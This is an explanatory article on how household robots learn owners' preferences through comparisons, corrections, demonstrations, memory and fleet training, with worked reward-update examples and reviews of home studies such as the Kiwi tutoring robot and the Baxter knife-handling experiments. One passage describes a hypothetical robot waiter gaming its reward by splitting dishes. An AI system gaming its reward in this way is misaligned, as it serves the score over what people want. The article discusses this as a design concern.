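# How household robots can learn from their owners' preferences after deployment

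## How a home robot can learn what its owner wants

A household robot can keep learning after it is sold, adapting its behaviour to its owners based on what they choose, correct, demonstrate or ask for. Researchers call this personalisation. A robot vacuum cleaner shows why it is useful. If the floor is dirty when the family sits down to dinner, the robot can clean right away, despite the noise, or wait until the table is empty. The manufacturer has to ship it with a rule for that situation, but no rule suits every home.

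People agree on some of what a home robot should do. In *Mind Your Manners!* (2020), raters on a crowd-sourcing platform did not think it appropriate for a robot to vacuum very close to people, and a manufacturer could build that rule into every machine. Other preferences differ from person to person. In *StARS*, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) used 444 people's ratings of what a robot might do in simulated living rooms, including vacuuming. Models that used only the scene predicted the ratings poorly; the best reached a correlation of 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers then added a set of numbers for each rater, which the model learned much as a film service learns its customers' tastes, and the correlation rose to 0.57. Much of the variation that had looked like noise therefore came from differences in taste, although the predictions were still far from perfect and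 the raters were judging pictures of rooms they did not live in.

One person's preferences can also be complicated. A participant in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023) already had a robot vacuum and objected to any machine that chose when to run, because she had to clear the floor first. She added, "I don't want it running when the kids are here," but would allow it if the children had tracked in a lot of dirt. Her rule depends on the clutter, the children and the dirt, and someone else's would depend on different things. The wishes of others in her home count too. A robot's owner is the person who bought it or holds its account, while a user is anyone who gives it instructions or feedback, and there may be several users at once.

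### What can change after the sale

A robot's policy is the rule or trained model it uses to choose its next action. With many policies, the robot tries to maximise a reward function, which is a numerical score of its behaviour. Engineers can write a reward function by hand, but they tend to leave things out. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) imagine a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves. This robot has no reason to avoid knocking over glasses as it hurries, and it could earn more points by splitting one dish into several smaller ones. In reward learning, the robot instead estimates the reward function from what people choose, correct, demonstrate or say.

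A robot can also change without a reward function, most simply by storing a setting. Robot vacuums, for example, let their owners schedule cleaning sessions and mark no-go areas. The robot follows these settings literally, and the owner can delete them to undo the change. However, a setting covers only the cases the owner thought of. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a discussion of consent between people and robots, points out that a vacuum will also encounter people in the house who do not own it.

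What a robot remembers about a home, such as where the mugs are kept, can go out of date. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) gives the example of someone who falls ill for a week and keeps their laptop open on the bedroom desk instead of in a backpack. The study compared language models that kept written summaries of the home with methods that kept the raw history of where the robot had seen each object. The raw history helped the robot find objects, and a model that could read this history did no better when it also wrote summaries.

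A robot can also keep its owner's preferences in memory. This is useful because a camera can't show whether a particular person who sets out a mug wants coffee or hot water for tea. The system in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps a written description of one user's routine. At the end of each day, a model that reads both images and text revises the description from the day's video and any feedback, without changing the neural networks. In a five-day test on recordings of a breakfast-and-desk routine, the delay before the system proposed the right help fell from about five seconds to about one. However, it also offered help when none was needed more often than systems without a memory did. *CarryOn* (2026) reports a similar memory on a real robot preparing sandwiches, which followed a user's revised preferences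 in 20 of 24 subtasks. It failed in the other four, an error rate that is tolerable for a choice of condiment but much less so for an allergy.

Changing a robot's reward function affects more of its behaviour than changing its memory. A line of text about tea affects how the robot handles tea, and perhaps other cases to which a language model can sensibly extend it. A reward function that weighs quiet against clean floors scores every behaviour that makes noise or picks up dirt, including those no user has commented on, so a wrong estimate of that trade-off affects all of them.

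A deeper form of learning changes the policy's weights, the numbers inside a trained network that determine what the robot does. Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. Retraining such a model can alter how the robot reaches, grips and recovers from a slip, even in situations very different from the one that prompted the retraining. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey by Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), found that developers still typically train robot policies offline and leave their weights unchanged after deployment.

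### What each kind of feedback tells the robot

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a single way to interpret almost any kind of feedback. It treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, some of them unstated, and assumes that people pick options with a higher reward more often. The robot has to work out what the options were and which robot behaviour each one stands for. For example, a user who presses the off switch during dinner could have done nothing instead. Doing nothing stands for the robot continuing along its path, and pressing the switch stands for the robot halting where it is. The press is therefore evidence that halting has the higher reward, and a robot that learns from it has a reason to stay away from the table tomorrow.

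In a pairwise comparison, the user sees two behaviours and says which they prefer. Almost anyone can do this, and it doesn't require steering the robot. But each answer carries at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no, and *Masked IRL* (2025) notes that learning one reward function from comparisons often takes thousands of them, more than a family would be willing to answer. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, reports a tenfold gain in data-efficiency over earlier methods when the robot picks the question whose answer should be most informative. The question must also be one a person can answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, give the example of an automated car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. An answer would halve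 the range of possible speeds, but the two options are too similar for a passenger to choose between.

A demonstration, in which a person shows the robot how to do the task, gives the robot more information than a comparison because the person could have shown it anything. Someone who guides the vacuum cleaner around the dining room and down the hall has chosen that route over every other. Demonstrations are harder to give, though, especially with a many-jointed arm, and people do not always act the way they want the robot to act. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer an automated car to drive more timidly than they do. The two kinds of feedback work well in sequence. In simulated tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became the better choice later, for fine adjustment.

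Users often give feedback only when something is going wrong, by pushing the robot's arm or taking over the controls. Such a correction is quick, but it changes many things at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe a person who drags an arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. The researchers propose keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person move the laptop instead, so that only the laptop can explain the correction. They tested this in a scene where a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. None of their models could learn from movements of the arm that the laptop was what mattered, but one came close to the true preference when it learned from movements of the laptop.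 Users also cannot express some preferences by pushing the arm, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, so it is still unknown whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

A user can say directly why they prefer one behaviour to another. "Avoid the rug" rules out every path across the rug and leaves other paths open. A robot can still go wrong by taking instructions literally. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water" perfectly. The robot can avoid this mistake by considering what else the user might have said, since a user who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Bıyık reports that learning from spoken feedback is almost twice as fast in elapsed time as learning from comparisons, since the user needs to watch only one behaviour before commenting and chooses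 which aspect of it to comment on.

### The state of the home as evidence

People also reveal their preferences unintentionally through the state of their homes. A neat row of shoes by the front door, for example, suggests that someone took the trouble to line them up. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that infers preferences from this kind of evidence. The robot observes a room once, when it arrives. The algorithm then searches for the reward function under which a person acting before the robot arrived would most probably have left the room in that state. It adds this inferred reward to the reward for the task the user has set.

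Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with a simulated resident, Alice. In one, the robot was told only to reach a door, and the shortest path led through a vase in the middle of a room that Alice had already crossed. The robot went round the vase, because a person who did not care about vases would probably have broken it already. In another world, the robot had no instructions, but there were two apples in a basket near some trees, and it began to pick apples. A third world contained a toy train and one remaining battery of an original two. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and put the battery in. Simpler methods that penalise any change to the room also avoided the vase, but they left the apples on the trees and let the train stop unless the task reward already included keeping it running.

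In the same tests, the robot broke the vase when the researchers moved it to a part of the room where Alice had no reason to walk, because its survival there was no longer evidence that she cared about it. A real home raises further problems, since the algorithm must be given in advance a model of how the world works and a list of the features that might matter. It also assumes that the resident chose the state of the room, but a mess may come from a bad back or a busy month. Shah and Krasheninnikov concede that a messy room would give their robot no reason to tidy.

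Later work has loosened some of these assumptions. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-built knowledge with learned models, and could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator from a single observed state. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) applies a related idea to tidying. Without asking the user, the robot infers where new objects belong from how the user has arranged others.

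### One learning step, with numbers

How an answer changes a robot is easiest to see with a pairwise comparison. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one behaviour. If behaviour A has reward R(A) and behaviour B has reward R(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability that the owner prefers A is 0.50, and it approaches 1 as A's reward increases relative to the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

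Suppose, as Bıyık and colleagues do, that the reward is a sum of features of the behaviour, each multiplied by a weight. The first feature represents a quiet meal and the second a promptly cleaned floor, so waiting until after dinner has the features (1, 0) and vacuuming during dinner has (0, 1). A new robot starts with the weights (0, 0), so both behaviours have a reward of 0 and the model gives a probability of 0.50 that the owner prefers to wait.

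The owner is asked, and prefers to wait. The model had put that answer at 0.50, so the gap between what happened and what it predicted is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, gives the standard update: multiply the gap by a step size, add the result to the score of the winner and subtract it from the score of the loser. With a step size of 1, the new weights are

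(0, 0) + 1 × 0.50 × [(1, 0) − (0, 1)] = (0.50, −0.50)

Waiting now has a reward of 0.50 and vacuuming a reward of −0.50. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73. One answer has raised the predicted probability that the owner prefers to wait from 0.50 to 0.73. Chess federations use the same rule to adjust players' ratings after a game.

A second identical answer raises the probability that waiting is the preferred behaviour only from 0.73 to 0.82, because the model already considered that answer more likely. If the second answer instead favours vacuuming during dinner, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.39, which is below where it started. The formula doesn't distinguish between an owner in a different mood and a visiting aunt, either of whom might have given that answer. A smaller step size would make the robot steadier but slower to adapt.

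What the robot learns also depends heavily on its list of features. With only these two features, it cannot distinguish a dinner party from a sandwich eaten alone, so it applies the owner's answer to both until somebody adds a feature that separates them.

### One home or a whole fleet

A robot that takes such steps using only its own household's answers has little data, but the data come from the people who live with the result. Fleet learning instead trains one model on data from many robots and sends it back to all of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 two-armed robots in *Learning while Deploying*. They first trained a vision-language-action model on stored data. The robots then ran this policy and sent back records of their successes, their failures and the moments when a person stepped in. A central program estimated which actions tended to lead to success and shifted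 the policy towards them. It then sent the new version to the robots, which used it to collect more data. The final shared policy averaged a 95 percent success rate across eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and the procedure typically needs only a few hours of robot time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) has since trained policies on fleets of up to 96 robots.

Wang and colleagues' robots learned skills, with a reward of 1 when a task ended in success and 0 otherwise. Households mostly agree on whether the tea got made, but they disagree on whether the vacuum cleaner should run during dinner. If half of all homes want it to wait and half want it to run, a single Bradley-Terry model trained on everybody's answers will predict a probability near 0.50 for either choice, the same as before training. If seven homes in ten prefer waiting, a shared policy that follows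 the majority will make the vacuum cleaner wait in all ten, including the three that want it to run.

A robot can combine the two kinds of learning. Ozbey and colleagues trained one model of living-room scenes on everyone's ratings and kept a separate set of numbers for each person. The model's accuracy rose fastest with the first few ratings. Lee and colleagues' design would also let many homes run the same networks, with a separate written memory for each home. In both designs, the manufacturer could keep improving the shared part without overwriting what a household has taught its robot.

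When a company or laboratory reports that a robot has learned what people want, the claim may refer to anything from a text file to a retrained network. Four questions help clarify it. Does the feedback come from the owner, another user, or a remote operator (someone the manufacturer usually pays to control or correct the robot from a distance)? What can that feedback change? What can it not change, and in particular, which hard constraints (limits the robot must keep however much reward it would gain by breaking them) apply? Did the researchers test the result with families at home over months, with volunteers in a laboratory, or only in simulation?

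## A tutoring robot that adapted to children at home

A tabletop robot called Kiwi tutored 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7 in their own homes for an average of 41 days. Families switched it on and off as they liked, and no researcher controlled it. The robot learned from each child's play how hard to make its mathematics games and how much help to give, as Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism*. The study predates the current generation of robots and language models, but it is still useful because the robot changed its own behaviour over several weeks in real homes and the researchers published the formulas it used.

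Kiwi introduced itself as a space explorer who needed the child's help to get home. The child helped by playing games on a touchscreen, such as dragging a certain number of moon rocks into a box or completing a pattern. The ten types of game each had five levels of difficulty. After a mistake, the robot gave a hint. The mildest hint was to repeat the task, and the strongest was to tell the child how many more objects to drag. If the child made more than five mistakes, the robot suggested trying something else.

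### Two tables of estimates

The robot used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a table of the estimated reward for each action in each situation. For difficulty, the situation was the game and the action was the level, so ten games and five levels made 50 entries.

Suppose the entry for moon rocks at level 3 is 1, and the robot receives a reward of 3 when the child plays that game at that level. With a step size of 0.5, the program moves the entry halfway towards the new reward, to 2. It mostly picks the level with the highest entry, but it has to try others occasionally to check whether they are better. Q-learning normally also counts expected future rewards, which matter when one choice affects the options that come next. Kiwi drew the next game at random regardless of the level it had just used, so the reward for the current game mattered most.

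The reward for difficulty depended on the level, c, and the number of mistakes:

R = c, if the child made five mistakes or fewer

R = −c, if the child made more than five

The robot received a reward of 4 when a child finished a level 4 game with three mistakes, and −4 when the child made six. The rewards therefore favored raising the difficulty until the child began to fail, with larger penalties for failures at higher levels.

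A separate Q-learning program chose how much help to give. It had four strengths of hint for each of the ten games, or 40 entries. If f is the strength of the hint, m the number of mistakes and h the number of times the child asked for help, the reward was

R = 5 − f / (m + h + 1), if the child made five mistakes or fewer

and the 5 disappeared if the child made more. After one mistake and no requests for help, the mildest hint scored 5 − 1/2 = 4.5 and the strongest 5 − 4/2 = 3, so the robot favoured mild hints as long as the child stayed within the limit. Dividing by the mistakes and requests made strong hints cheaper for a child who was struggling. It also had an odd side effect, since the strongest hint scored 3 after one mistake but 4.33 after five.

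The researchers gave the tables starting values by predicting how well a new child would do. They based the predictions on data from 31 preschool children without autism, each of whom they had already watched play with a robot tutor for one session.

### The cost of the robot's early mistakes

The difficulty setting took more than 100 games to begin to settle, or about ten sessions at the usual pace. The help setting began to settle after only 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help. Children played about 300 games on average, so for a typical child, the robot was still adjusting the difficulty during at least the first third of those games. Two children played too few games for the difficulty to settle.

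A program that learns in simulation can make thousands of bad choices without affecting anyone, but when a robot learns in a home, a child has to sit through each one. Clabaugh and colleagues had usable recordings of seven children, who were engaged 65 percent of the time on average, with no rise or fall over the month. Children whose best level turned out to be low were less engaged, and the correlation was strong (0.84). The researchers attribute this to the many games these children met that were too hard before the robot found their level. This is plausible, but with only seven children it is hard to rule out the simpler explanation that children who find mathematics difficult are less interested in mathematics games at any level.

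One bad experience can also be enough to put a child off a robot. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied ten children aged 4 to 6 who had a storytelling robot at home for eight days.

A boy of that age asked the robot for another story, but it did not tell one because of a speech recognition error. He later said he disliked the robot because "she doesn't want to talk to me." Eight of the nine children who said how they felt about the robot liked or loved it.

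Designers can shorten the search in several ways. They can start every child on easy games and move up, though able children will be a little bored. They can also use a fixed rule. In an earlier month-long home study of autistic children, Scassellati and colleagues (2018) changed the difficulty once a child's past performance crossed a set threshold. A third option is to use data from other people. The model that Ozbey and colleagues trained on ratings of living-room scenes includes a prediction based on the scene alone, which makes its guesses more stable for a person who has given few ratings. They tested this on stored ratings. The results with Kiwi, whose first estimates came from children without autism, suggest that it matters whose data the robot uses.

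### Did the adaptation help?

Sixteen children took a standard mathematics test before and after their time with Kiwi. Their scores rose by an average of 7.0 points on numerical operations and 7.1 on mathematical reasoning, on a scale where the national average is about 100. Clabaugh and colleagues credit the personalised robot with these gains.

The evidence that the robot's adaptation helped the children learn is weak, because there was no control group. The children were all in full-time education and therapy during the study, and children often do better on a test the second time they take it. Practising mathematics with a robot that never adapted might have helped just as much. Two of the 16 children used the system before it was finished and have no personalisation data, but their scores are included in the average.

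One child's results fit the claim especially poorly. Neither setting stabilized for this child, who still gained 15 points on numerical operations and 12 on reasoning, both among the five largest gains on those tests. The researchers suggest that a low starting score left more room to improve. The paper gives the number of games this child played as 129 in one place and 592 in another, so it is unclear how much the child practiced. The child who practiced least gained less than average, as one would expect if practice mattered more than adaptation.

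It is also uncertain how well the robot found each child's level. The researchers judged this from the average reward across each child's games so far, which levels off as games accumulate even if the robot learns nothing. They also cite the match between the average reward and the children's scores on the first mathematics test, but a robot that picked levels at random would have shown a similar match, because stronger children finish more games at every level.

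The obvious test would have been to give some children the same robot and games with levels chosen at random. Clabaugh and colleagues explain that autistic people differ so much in their symptoms and severity that researchers usually compare each child before and after the intervention. These differences make a small trial hard to interpret, but they are also a reason to assign children at random, since a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the robot's effect from the school's. The researchers could also have compared each child only with themselves by alternating weeks of adaptive and random difficulty.

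Randomised trials with autistic children are possible. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a review of 34 randomised trials published between 2015 and 2024, includes nine with autistic children and adolescents. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week randomised trial in the homes of 40 autistic children, although the robot did not learn.

### A goal the family did not choose

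Ratings from the study's three pairs of siblings show how much depended on the robot's design. In two pairs, the older child rated the robot as more adaptable and more useful than the younger one did. The researchers think that one of the younger siblings was not yet able to engage with the games as well. In the third pair, the older child, aged 7, gave the lowest ratings for both, probably because even the hardest games were too easy. Kiwi could choose only among the five levels it came with, so it could not learn to make the games any harder.

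The designers also set the reward in advance. Suppose a child always finishes level 2 games but fails one level 4 game in five. Level 2 earns the robot an average of 2, while level 4 earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4, so the robot would choose level 4. Some parents would agree, but parents whose child takes half an hour to recover from a failure would much rather have level 2, and they had no way to tell the robot. The researchers interviewed families every two weeks and asked the children whether they felt that Kiwi knew them, but they used the answers to evaluate the robot, not to train it.

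Kiwi therefore learned how to pursue a given goal but did no reward learning. This arrangement is common. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes robots for education, therapy and assistance that adapt to a person over repeated meetings while staying within predefined task boundaries. There is a good case for fixing a mathematics tutor's goal in advance, since a child allowed to set the reward might choose the easiest game every time.

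### Home studies in 2025 and 2026

More recent home studies have mostly relied on people to personalise the robots. In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues (2025) placed robots with 32 older adults in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands for two to six weeks. Family members and professional carers used an app to set the reminders and suggestions that the robot spoke aloud. Personalisation and interactivity were the most important influences on the experience of the study's 90 participants, who included these caregivers. The robot responded to touch but not to speech.

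In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a reminder robot followed a customised plan for each of eight families for about four days. In *Co-STAR* (2026), Akinrintoyo and Salomons gave nine people with dementia a robot that led memory and language exercises at home for a week. Participants had shared details beforehand, such as their jobs, travels and hobbies, which the researchers wrote into the sessions. They completed 31 sessions, about half of those planned. Participants often enjoyed the memories the exercises brought back, but their most consistent complaint was that the robot seemed scripted, and one man said he had "expected it to react."

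Language models can make a robot more responsive without weeks of trial and error. In the storytelling study by Antony and colleagues, parents chose four words for their child to learn and themes the child liked, and a language model wrote the stories. During a session, another model replied to what the child said and chose a teaching strategy, such as offering fewer options. After eight days, the children recognised on average 2.6 more of their four words than before. This study had no control group either, so it cannot show how much the personal themes contributed. The families also adapted to the robot. Children spoke more slowly and loudly so that it would understand them, and some parents hushed siblings or moved it to a quieter room.

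The trial by Meng and colleagues raises a harder question about what a home robot should learn to do. It followed 40 children, aged 5 to 9, who already used a commercial talking robot. Half kept the robot for eight weeks, and the other half had it put away. Anxiety fell among the children who kept it, but their guardians' ratings of their social motivation also fell, from 35.1 to 30.2. Among the children without it, those ratings rose from 32.8 to 41.2. The guardians knew which group their child was in, which may have influenced their ratings, but the children without the robot also improved at a test of reading emotions from pictures of eyes. More than half of their families reported doing more activities together, so the benefit may have come partly from time with their parents.

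The children who kept the robot gave it an average of 98 out of 100 for usability. A robot that learned to maximise use or enjoyment would have received little feedback suggesting it should change, even though the children's social skills were not improving. Clabaugh and colleagues at least measured mathematics skills with a separate test, so their results did not depend only on how well children played the robot's own games.

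Home studies also remain small, because the robots must keep working without an engineer nearby. Maja Matarić, who led the Kiwi project, also worked on *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (Kian, Ignatova and colleagues, 2026), which tested a robot that guides anxious university students through therapy exercises. The laboratory study had 103 participants, but the six-week home study had four. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) took place in a research home at Georgia Tech rather than in participants' homes. People who care for older adults taught tasks to a pair of robot arms there over three visits. A planned six-week trial, *Personalized robotic interventions for apathy in dementia*, will randomly assign patients to one of three treatments in their own homes. In the group using a remotely operated robot,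 the exercises will get harder at fixed weekly intervals, so the trial will not test whether a robot can learn the right difficulty.

Even six weeks is short compared with how long a family may keep a robot. Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, interviewed 19 families four years after the families had received a reading robot for a preschool child. The children had outgrown the robot's lessons, but 18 of the families still had it. Some used it to play music, and others kept it as a memento.

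## Teaching a robot arm by comparing, correcting and demonstrating

Researchers at Cornell University taught a two-armed robot called Baxter to carry a knife safely past a person at a grocery checkout. The video in Tech Briefs' *Robot Learns Context-Driven User Preferences & How to Safely Handle a Knife* shows the three rounds of feedback. Before training, Baxter swung the knife very close to the person. In the first round, the user moved the arm by hand so that the knife stayed further away. In the second, Baxter displayed its three top-ranked motions in a simulator, and the user ranked the third one first. In the last, the user rotated the knife. Baxter then kept the blade at a distance and pointed it away from people, even in new settings.

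An arm can go wrong in many more ways than Kiwi could with its five levels of difficulty, because it can carry a knife between the same two points along infinitely many paths. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) describes the method behind the video, which the researchers call coactive learning. The user only has to make the robot's proposed motion slightly better, rather than demonstrate a whole motion with a seven-jointed arm. They compare this to using a search engine, where it is hard to name the best web page for a query but easy to click on a result that is better than the top one.

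### How the reward weights move

As in the vacuum cleaner example, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and all the weights start at zero. A planner generates a batch of possible motions, and the robot proposes the one with the highest reward. The user either accepts it or improves it, and the robot then updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + features of the user's motion − features of the robot's motion

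Suppose there are two features, the gap between the knife and the person and the length of any detour, both in units of ten centimetres. The robot proposes a direct path with a gap of 1, or (1, 0). The user moves the arm outwards, giving a gap of 3 and a detour of 1, or (3, 1). The new weights are

(0, 0) + (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1)

The robot's original path now has a reward of 2 and the user's path a reward of 7, so the robot will propose something more like the user's path next time.

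The weight of 1 on detours is a mistake. The user accepted a longer path only to get more distance, but the update adjusts the weight of every feature that changed. More feedback can fix this. If the robot next proposes (3, 2) and the user shortens the path to (3, 1), the weights become (2, 0), and the robot no longer favors detours for their own sake. Unlike the Bradley-Terry update, this update doesn't shrink as the robot's predictions improve.

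The real system used many more features, including the posture of the arm, the tilt of the object and how much it shook. The researchers also labelled objects as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic, and gave the robot separate weights for pairs of these properties. A correction that moves a knife away from something fragile therefore also affects how the robot carries scissors past a wine glass. A few corrections could carry over to new objects in this way, but the researchers had to label each object's properties for the robot.

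Jain and colleagues also prove a limit on the robot's average regret, which is the gap in reward between the motions it proposes and the best ones available, judged by the user's own preferences. If each piece of feedback closes a fraction α of that gap on average, then after T rounds the average regret is at most on the order of

1 / (α√T) + (average shortfall) / α

where the shortfall is the amount by which feedback misses that standard. Small improvements make learning slower but do not prevent it, and the first term halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The second term does not shrink if the user keeps making the same mistake.

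### What opposite feedback would have taught

Baxter learned from its user to keep the knife away from people, so a different user could have taught it something else. Suppose the robot had proposed the wide path, (3, 1), and the user had pulled the arm in to (1, 0). The weights would then have been (−2, −1), the first result with its signs reversed, and the robot would have preferred to pass closer. A user might do this without malice, because they are in a hurry and want the knife to arrive by the shortest route. The researchers did not try this, but their update treats both corrections the same way. The mathematical guarantee would hold for this user too, because it measures regret against whatever the user wants.

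The planner offers a little protection because it looks for paths without collisions, but a path that takes a blade within a centimetre of someone's cheek still counts as collision-free. Users also previewed the motions in a simulator, because the robot's early proposals could be far from what they wanted. A preview lets users reject a dangerous motion, but it doesn't help if they approve of the motion.

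The researchers also tested hand-written rules as an alternative to learning from feedback. An expert rated 1,300 motions for checkout tasks, and the team measured how well each method ranked them, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In tasks where the robot moved things such as knives near people, hand-written preferences scored 0.33, barely above the 0.31 of a planner that ignored preferences. Coactive learning averaged 0.90 over 20 rounds of feedback. However, the researchers' example of a hand-written rule is to keep a flower vase upright. A rule that set a minimum distance between blades and people might have done much better, and a robot could treat that distance as a hard constraint while learning everything else.

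Five people who had not worked on the project then trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks until they were satisfied. They needed an average of three re-rankings, two corrections by hand and five and a half minutes per task. They mostly re-ranked motions on the easy tasks and moved the arm more often on the hard ones, where they needed to fix a particular point in the path. After about five rounds of feedback, they rated the resulting motions above those of a model trained on the expert's ratings. Two of the five gave that model low scores, which suggests their preferences differed from the expert's.

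The method also worked on household tasks. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) tested a PR2 robot on 35 of them, such as pouring water and carrying it past a laptop. Coactive learning scored 0.85 on the same scale, against 0.44 for hand-written preferences. But only two people taught this robot, both students who already knew the software for adjusting its path on a screen.

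### One reward from three kinds of feedback

Coactive learning depends on its list of features. If the list leaves out something the user cares about, the robot wrongly attributes the user's feedback to the features on the list. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) tests the effect of a missing feature with 100 simulated users, who each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues' earlier method for learning from both demonstrations and comparisons did well when it had all three relevant features. With one missing, the robot's motions got worse as it received more answers, because it interpreted every answer in terms of the other two.

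Mehta and Losey replace the list with a neural network that assigns a reward to any position of the arm and the objects around it. The network needs many examples of better and worse behaviour, but a person will provide only a handful. The method creates the rest by assuming that whatever the user did was better than nearby alternatives.

When a user guides the arm through a demonstration, the program makes slightly bent copies of the path and trains the network to give the user's version a higher reward. A correction usually covers only part of a motion, so the program compares the corrected part with what the robot had been doing and with bent copies of the correction. When a user compares two motions, the program makes no copies and learns only which one the user prefers, since the user may dislike both. The program scores all three kinds of feedback with the Bradley-Terry formula and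 adds up the errors, so users can give the three kinds in any order.

The assumption behind the copies can fail, for example when a user's hand drifts while guiding the arm. The network then learns to score the drifting path above straighter ones until other feedback contradicts it. The network also has to learn features that an engineer could have specified. When the researchers gave every method all the relevant features, their method did no better than the older ones and sometimes did worse. It outperformed them when features were missing.

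Many methods have the robot turn a learned reward into behaviour by trial and error. Mehta and Losey avoid this because it would be slow and possibly dangerous next to a person. Their program calculates a high-reward path directly. It also trains three networks on the same feedback and can ask the user about pairs of motions that the networks rank differently.

In the user study, 15 people from the campus community taught a real robot arm that knew nothing about the task. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to reach a goal while keeping its distance from the person, and five to scoop and pour. Each person used four learning methods and gave each method six pieces of feedback. For the unified method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The unified method had the lowest average regret on all three tasks. It clearly beat a method that copied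 demonstrations directly on two of the tasks, and clearly beat a method that combined demonstrations with comparisons on the third. Its lead over the remaining method could have been due to chance.

Participants also rated the unified method as the best learner. Teaching it took about ten minutes, while two of the others took more than fifteen, and the researchers acknowledge that this difference may have affected people's preferences. The methods received different mixtures of feedback, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the mixture and how much from the algorithm.

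Like Baxter, the robot in this study had to learn from its users to keep its distance from them. Mehta and Losey write that, unless designers impose limits, they "cannot guarantee that our robot will learn human-friendly behaviors." Designers can set such limits in the step that calculates the path, restricting the arm's speed and where it may go, whatever reward the network has learned.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

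Even a user whose priorities never change will want different motions at different times. An arm can pass over a cold stove but should keep well away from a hot one. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) argues that the robot should not have to learn a new reward function for each case. The user cares about safety throughout, and the stove's heat only changes how much the distance from it matters.

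The method teaches the robot this relationship through feature queries. In a feature query, users compare two situations and choose the one in which the robot better respects a single feature, rather than the one they prefer overall, as they would in an ordinary comparison. For the feature "distance from the laptop", for example, a user might see an empty mug near the laptop in one picture and a full mug near it in the other, and choose the one with the empty mug. Users can also answer that the two are equal, for instance when the stove is off in both pictures and the distance from it makes no difference. The robot uses the answers to adjust each feature to the situation, and then learns the trade-offs between the adjusted features from ordinary comparisons.

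With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy. It was also up to 15 percent more accurate when it had only five to ten comparisons. But this reduction applies only to the final stage, after every method had received 100 preparatory answers, or 300 when all three features depended on the situation. If an older method then needed 50 comparisons and the new one needed 5, the totals would be 150 and 105, a reduction of 30 percent rather than 90 percent. The new method would save the person more effort if the robot could later reuse the adjusted features for other tasks.

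The researchers also tested the feature queries with 12 people aged 22 to 65. After 50 practice queries, each participant answered 100 about how far a robot carrying a utensil should stay from a person, and another 100 about its distance from a stove. They then rated what the robot had learned from the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 answers. The result from 25 answers matched their preferences better than the unadjusted feature, and 50 answers worked better than 25, but further answers helped little. The participants judged these results on a screen, and the researchers did not test whether the tenfold saving holds for real people.

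The participants disagreed about how the sharpness of the utensil should affect its distance from a person. Six shared a general preference, and the other six described five variations on it. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues see this as a reason to personalise. A manufacturer could start every robot with the most common preference and let users adjust it, but would still have to set a minimum distance between sharp objects and people that no user could reduce.

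### Learning from remarks and from the user's own work

Answering 100 queries is tedious, so researchers have looked for feedback that conveys more at a time or takes no extra effort. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), users watch one motion and say how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove." The system first learns from pairs of motions, each labelled with a sentence describing how they differ. It can then estimate what the motion the user saw would be like farther from the stove, and train the reward function to prefer that version. This is the same principle as coactive learning, except that the user describes the improvement instead of making it. The system also takes into account what the user could have mentioned instead, such as the arm's speed.

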